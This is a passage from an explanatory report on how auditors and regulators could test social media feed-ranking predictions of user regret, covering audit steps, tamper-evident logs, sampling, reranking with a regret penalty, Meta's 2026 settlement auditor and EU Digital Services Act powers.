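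| 2. Preserve logs | Predictions, weights, candidates and items shown, with dates | What the system predicted before a clip appeared | Delete the log, or save only the posts shown |
| 3. Sample viewings at random | An index of all viewings | Figures that hold for all users | Supply a ready-made extract |
| 4. Survey those users | A way for an outside firm to contact them | How often people regret what they watched | Refuse contact on privacy grounds |
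| 5. Test calibration by group | Predictions matched to answers and ages | Whether the predictions are right for teenagers | Release only the overall average |
| 6. Compare with a holdout | Records of random assignment, and the same survey for both groups | How much regret ranking causes | Give the holdout an unusually bad feed |
| 7. Rerun the ranking | Saved candidates and the value formula | How much predicted regret was avoidable, and at what cost in engagement | Leave out the candidates that lost |

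An auditor can't do this just by using the app. A test account posing as a teenager can show how many diet clips appear after it lingers on one, but there is no real user behind it to report regret, and the app doesn't display its predictions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that, for AI systems in general, auditors need more than outside queries. They also need a model's internal numbers and the code, documentation and internal test results that surround it. For a feed, the surrounding records matter most, and an auditor could complete all seven steps without taking away a copy of the ranking model, which weakens the objection that an audit would expose trade secrets.

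In the first step, the auditor should trace the finished feed back through the code, as Bekavac and Mayer did with X's feed, rather than rely on the company's own list of predictions, which may be incomplete. At Instagram, for example, a column name in survey slides suggested that a model was scoring posts for negative social comparison. Bekavac and Mayer found that parts of the code were missing, but an auditor inside the company could ask for them.

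Even if a company never built a regret model, an auditor could train one on the answers from step 4, using the main model's predictions as inputs, as Meta does for Reels. This would show what the company could have learned from predictions it already made, which is close to what a negligence claim requires. It wouldn't show what the company actually knew, since the auditor built the model.

### Keeping the sample honest

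The auditor should choose which viewings to survey after they have happened, because a platform that knew which users were about to be surveyed could give them a gentler feed for a week. Until 2015, Volkswagen similarly sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted.

The company might still alter the log before handing it over. To guard against this, it could send the auditor a cryptographic hash of the log every night. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one entry produces a different string. The auditor then draws viewings at random the next morning, when the company can no longer replace unfavorable entries without being detected. The company could still have logged false predictions in the first place, so the auditor should also have it run a few hundred saved requests through the saved model and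 check that the results match the log.

A random sample of viewings overrepresents heavy users. Suppose ten heavy users watch 500 clips a day each, and 90 others watch 50. The heavy users account for 5,000 of the 9,500 viewings, so about 53% of the sample would come from a tenth of the people. The sample is suitable for estimating how often a viewing ends in regret, but misleading for estimating how many people have regrets. If the auditor records each person's chance of selection, the same survey can be used to estimate both.

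Teenagers need a larger share of the sample than their share of viewings. If they make up 5% of viewings, 10,000 answers will include about 500 from them, and a regret rate near 30% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. With 2,000 answers from teenagers, the margin falls to about 2 points. The auditor can then give those answers less weight when calculating a total for all users.

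An outside firm should ask the questions the next day, with fixed wording and a still from the clip as a reminder. It will probably have to pay people to answer, because few Kuaishou users do so for free. It should also ask their age, because a fifteen-year-old who told the app she was twenty would otherwise count as an adult.

A company could make its ranking look good by comparison by filling the holdout group's date-ordered feed with spam. The auditor should check that both groups have the same filters for spam and rule-breaking posts.

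### Rerunning the feed with different weights

For each saved request, the auditor has the candidate posts, their predictions and the value formula. The simplest change is to subtract a penalty for predicted regret:

*s*′(*c*) = *s*(*c*) − *λ* *r*(*c*),

where *s*(*c*) is the company's score for candidate *c*, *r*(*c*) is its predicted regret, and *λ* is a penalty that the auditor chooses.

In the first example of Ines's feed, the diet clip scored 0.27 and her friend's holiday photo 0.25. Suppose their predicted regret is 45% and 5%. With *λ* at 0.05, both posts score 0.2475 after the penalty, and any larger *λ* puts the photo first. Swapping them lowers the company's original score for that position by 0.02 and predicted regret by 40 percentage points.

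The auditor then repeats the calculation over a million viewings for several penalties. The results below are invented.

| Penalty *λ* | Predicted regret | Predicted watch time per viewing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20.0 seconds |
| 0.05 | 27% | 19.9 seconds |
| 0.20 | 24% | 19.4 seconds |
| 1.00 | 20% | 17.0 seconds |

The smallest penalty would avoid 30,000 predicted regrets and reduce watch time by 0.5%. Raising the penalty from 0.20 to 1.00 would avoid another 40,000, but that increase would remove 12% of the original watch time. A court might think it unreasonable to refuse the smallest penalty but quite reasonable to refuse the increase. If managers had seen such a table and left the penalty at zero, the evidence would resemble the record of Facebook's P(Bad for the World) experiments. If nobody had made such a table before the audit, it could still show that a precaution would have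 reduced watch time only slightly.

For this step, the company has to save its predictions for the candidate posts it didn't show as well as for those it did. With 500 candidates, 15 predictions each and four bytes per prediction, one request takes up 30 kilobytes. A million requests would take up 30 gigabytes, which fits on a phone, so limited storage is not a good reason to discard the predictions.

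The estimates could be wrong in either direction. A smaller model chose the 500 candidates, and if it favoured engagement, it may have discarded posts that people would have been glad to see. The rerun would then understate what the company could achieve. But a penalty favours clips whose regret the model underestimates, so real regret would probably fall by less than predicted.

A rerun also can't show how people would respond to a different feed. Ines might close the app sooner, or she might trust it more and come back more often. So the auditor should ask for a live trial of the most promising penalty, with the same next-day survey. A company that wanted to exaggerate how much the penalty reduces watch time could end the trial after a few weeks, before watch time could recover as it did at YouTube.

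Some platforms' logs may already contain the equivalent of a trial. If X had turned on its optional feature for varying the weights at random, an auditor could compare survey answers from days when the penalty for a predicted objection was high with answers from days when it was low.

### What Meta's auditor may examine

The states' settlement with Meta became enforceable through a consent judgment, a court order whose terms both sides had agreed to. Judge Gonzalez Rogers signed it on 26 August 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), Meta and a committee of state attorneys general must jointly choose an independent auditor, and Meta must pay the auditor's reasonable costs.

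The auditor can question staff and examine raw data, systems, internal documents and messages. California's announcement, quoted in OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026), calls this "expansive access to information and resources". But the material must be unprivileged and reasonably relevant to whether Meta has carried out the agreed measures.

Each reporting period lasts four quarters. The auditor then sends Meta a draft, considers its comments and writes a final report. If the first period began in late October 2026, when the auditor's term was due to start, the first final report would arrive around January 2028. The public will get an executive summary without confidential material. The auditor's recommendations are mostly non-binding, but Meta must prepare a plan to correct any material weakness and get the auditor's approval for that plan.

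It is uncertain whether this remit covers ranking predictions, and the answer here is inferred from published accounts of the agreement's terms. The best argument that it does is based on the agreement's category of "Sensitive Aggregate Content", which covers posts that are acceptable individually but may be harmful in quantity. It includes discussion of nutrition, personal achievements in weight and fitness, and people's accounts of their own mental distress. "What I eat in a day" posts would very likely qualify. Meta must maintain measures that interrupt teenagers' repeated exposure to such content.

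To check those measures, the auditor would need to know which posts Meta's classifiers label as sensitive, how many sensitive posts they miss, and what individual teenagers saw. The miss rate is an obvious request because Meta's own study found that its earlier screening tools missed nearly all such content. Classifier scores and records of items shown therefore seem within the auditor's remit.

Predictions of hides or regret are harder to include. Meta could say that none of the agreed measures depends on them, and the auditor could reply that they help explain why the feed returns to diet clips after an interruption. Much would depend on the work plan, which sets the audit's methods, metrics and scope. The auditor, Meta and the states must agree on the plan within 90 days of the auditor's appointment. If they can't, the auditor may set a fair and reasonable one. An ambitious auditor could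 include a survey of teenagers and a test of the predictions, though Meta could contest the cost. The published accounts don't mention any power for the auditor to order a holdout or change the weights in the value formula.

Ines would gain nothing directly, because she is nineteen and the measures protect users aged 13 to 17.

The judgment does require outside testing of one kind of prediction, a user's age. Any commercial method Meta uses may mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults, and no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds. An accredited tester must check the method every year, including how well it performs by age, race, gender and disability. A similar rule could cover predicted regret, but the tester would have to check those predictions against survey answers, whereas age can be checked against a birth certificate.

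Meta has also accepted outside checks on part of a ranking system. The US Justice Department alleged that Meta's algorithms for housing ads took account of people's race, sex and age. In the settlement, described in Next TV's *Meta's Targeted Ad System Now Under Court Oversight*, Meta agreed to use a system that brings the demographics of the people who see a housing ad closer to those of the people eligible to see it. A third party was to verify that the system met set metrics, with court oversight until June 2026. That reviewer could work from counts of who saw each ad, but measuring regret requires asking users.

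### Criticisms of the audit

*Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026) reports that Meta whistleblowers and others regard the auditor as a key part of the settlement, and that New Mexico could not get comparable enforcement terms in its own court order. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, expects the auditor to ensure that the protections are "actually effective". The auditor's formal task is only to review whether Meta has implemented the measures, though some of the data Meta must supply concern effectiveness, such as how well its prompts to take a break work for heavy users.

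Jeff Allen, a co-founder of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, welcomes independent checks on Meta's statements but told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents then couldn't judge the data for themselves. The executive summaries only partly solve this problem, because a summary could describe Meta's classifier for sensitive posts as "improved" without giving its miss rate, leaving an outside statistician with nothing to check.

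Arturo Béjar goes further in his criticism. He wants Meta to have "effectiveness obligations", which would require its measures to produce substantially different results from its past efforts. He says the level of harm "must be independently measured and capture the harm that young people experience". That is essentially step 4, but the published accounts of the settlement don't list any duty to carry it out. Without an independent survey, the auditor could confirm that every agreed feature works without learning whether teenagers regret less of what they watch.

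*Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), from the privacy group Center for Digital Democracy, objects that the settlement leaves ranking and advertising largely alone. The group wants outsiders to inspect the systems Meta uses to decide which users are children. The same reasoning would support inspecting the ranking model too, because Meta builds both systems and has a commercial interest in their output.

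Meta and the states had until 26 October to choose an auditor. By early December, there was no public report that they had chosen one.

Meta's announcement also described an independent research foundation and said Meta would share consenting users' data with it. Researchers could match such data to surveys, which would suit the calibration test well. But PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the agreement or the judgment, so the states probably can't enforce that promise.

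### What European regulators can demand

The Digital Services Act gives regulators broader access than the American states obtained. Regulators can demand the data needed to check a very large platform's compliance, and can require the platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender. The European Commission can also inspect a company's premises and order it to keep documents. The Commission doesn't have to limit itself to a list of agreed features, because the platform's duty to assess risks is much wider.

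The Commission has used these powers on recommenders. In October 2024 it asked YouTube and Snapchat for the parameters their algorithms use to recommend content, and for information about the algorithms' role in risks such as addictive behaviour. In January 2025 it ordered X to preserve internal documents about future changes to its recommender until the end of that year, unless the investigation finished sooner. An order like this could preserve the weights and the reasons for changing them, but it might not preserve a prediction that a server computed and discarded, such as the 2% for Ines, unless the Commission asked for predictions specifically.

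Officials told Martin (2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*) that the November 2026 finding against TikTok's "rabbit holes" was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. TikTok's own risk assessments had already identified some of the problems. The Commission wants TikTok to change how its algorithm prioritises recommendations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026). It had already told TikTok in February to adapt its recommender, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*.

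If TikTok proposed new weights, the Commission could rerun the feed on saved requests with those weights and measure how many fewer videos about sadness or body image the same users would have seen. It would need labels for the videos but not a regret model. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a platform can avoid a fine by making binding commitments before the final decision, so the Commission may have to judge such a proposal before anyone has tried it on users.

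The act also requires yearly independent audits. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, and must give it access to all relevant data. The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the act, including the duty to assess risks, and could decide that a careful assessment should have examined predicted regret. The act does not require the auditor to test whether the predictions are accurate.

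ChatGPT may soon face the same scrutiny. The Commission designated it a very large search engine in August 2026, and most of the resulting duties begin four months after a company is notified. Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* that the act has no separate category for very large AI platforms and that ChatGPT qualified because it now includes search. It is therefore unclear how much the Commission could ask about OpenAI's distress detectors, which work on conversations that may involve no searching.

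### What researchers can obtain

Since October 2025, researchers approved by national regulators have been able to request non-public data from very large platforms to study risks in the EU. Examples in the detailed rules include the data used to personalise recommendations and the results of experiments on new features. In principle, a research team could ask for the predictions attached to a random sample of viewings, or for the results of an existing holdout.

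The company can resist a request by asking the regulator to amend it, either because the company doesn't have the data or because disclosure would endanger confidential information such as trade secrets. The first ground gives it another reason to delete predictions quickly. It can also dispute what counts as data. The act never defines the word, and platforms tend to interpret it as aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets, according to a summary of *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026). The calibration test wouldn't work on aggregated data, because nobody can match an average prediction to one person's survey answer.

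Even access to public posts has been difficult to enforce. The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Researchers elsewhere generally have less access. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to tell whether measures like those in the Meta settlement work. She points out that Twitter withdrew its free research access in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later. Public posts would not have revealed predictions, but they let outsiders study what was spreading without asking the company's permission each time.

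### Predictions of distress as private records

The records that an auditor needs would be dangerous if others obtained them. A year of predictions could show that a company's model rated Ines as probably distressed in March and improving by June. An insurer, a blackmailer, or a former partner's lawyer in a custody case might want that record. The company's own lawyers could use it to argue that she was ill before the diet clips appeared. The record might also be wrong, as flags for rare conditions often are.

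The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to information about health, and the EU's highest court held in 2022 that data can qualify even if they reveal something sensitive only indirectly. An explicit distress score would very probably qualify, while a single prediction of "not interested" probably would not. Several months of high predicted regret for diet clips, however, might reveal an eating disorder.

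In *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (September 2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, raises concerns about the accuracy and transparency of what recommenders infer. It also says that a platform that identifies systemic risks will probably have to carry out a formal privacy assessment, and that collecting less data can reduce those risks. A platform could cite that advice when it deletes its predictions. The advice doesn't rule out keeping a small sample for a defined audit, but it does count against storing everyone's predictions for years in case somebody sues.

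The EDPB also says in the guidelines that a platform should stop profiling a user who has chosen a feed without profiling, so there should be no new predictions about that user to audit. The holdout comparison would still work, because it needs only survey answers from people whose feeds are unranked. The EDPB adds that platforms should not permanently store an age estimate on the basis of the act's child-protection duty alone, which is another reason to ask for ages in the survey.

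An auditor can do most of an audit without knowing who the viewers are. Suppose the company gives each of 10,000 sampled viewings a random code and sends only the auditor a file of codes and predictions. The survey firm sends the auditor a second file with the same codes, the survey answers and each person's age group, but no names. The auditor joins the two files, calculates the results and deletes the rows.

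The company must not receive the joined rows, because it could look up the codes and learn which users had reported distress. It should get only totals for fairly large groups, because a table entry based on three thirteen-year-olds could identify them even without names. The survey firm will also need a plan for helping any teenager who reports serious distress.

This arrangement would satisfy a regulator, who needs figures for groups, but it would not help Ines in court, because she needs her own record. If she lived in the EU, she could ask the company for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, which would very likely include any predictions it had kept. The company could also let users choose to have its predictions about them saved in a file that only they can release. Ines would have had to make that choice before the spring, though, and at that point she had no reason to think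 she would need the file.
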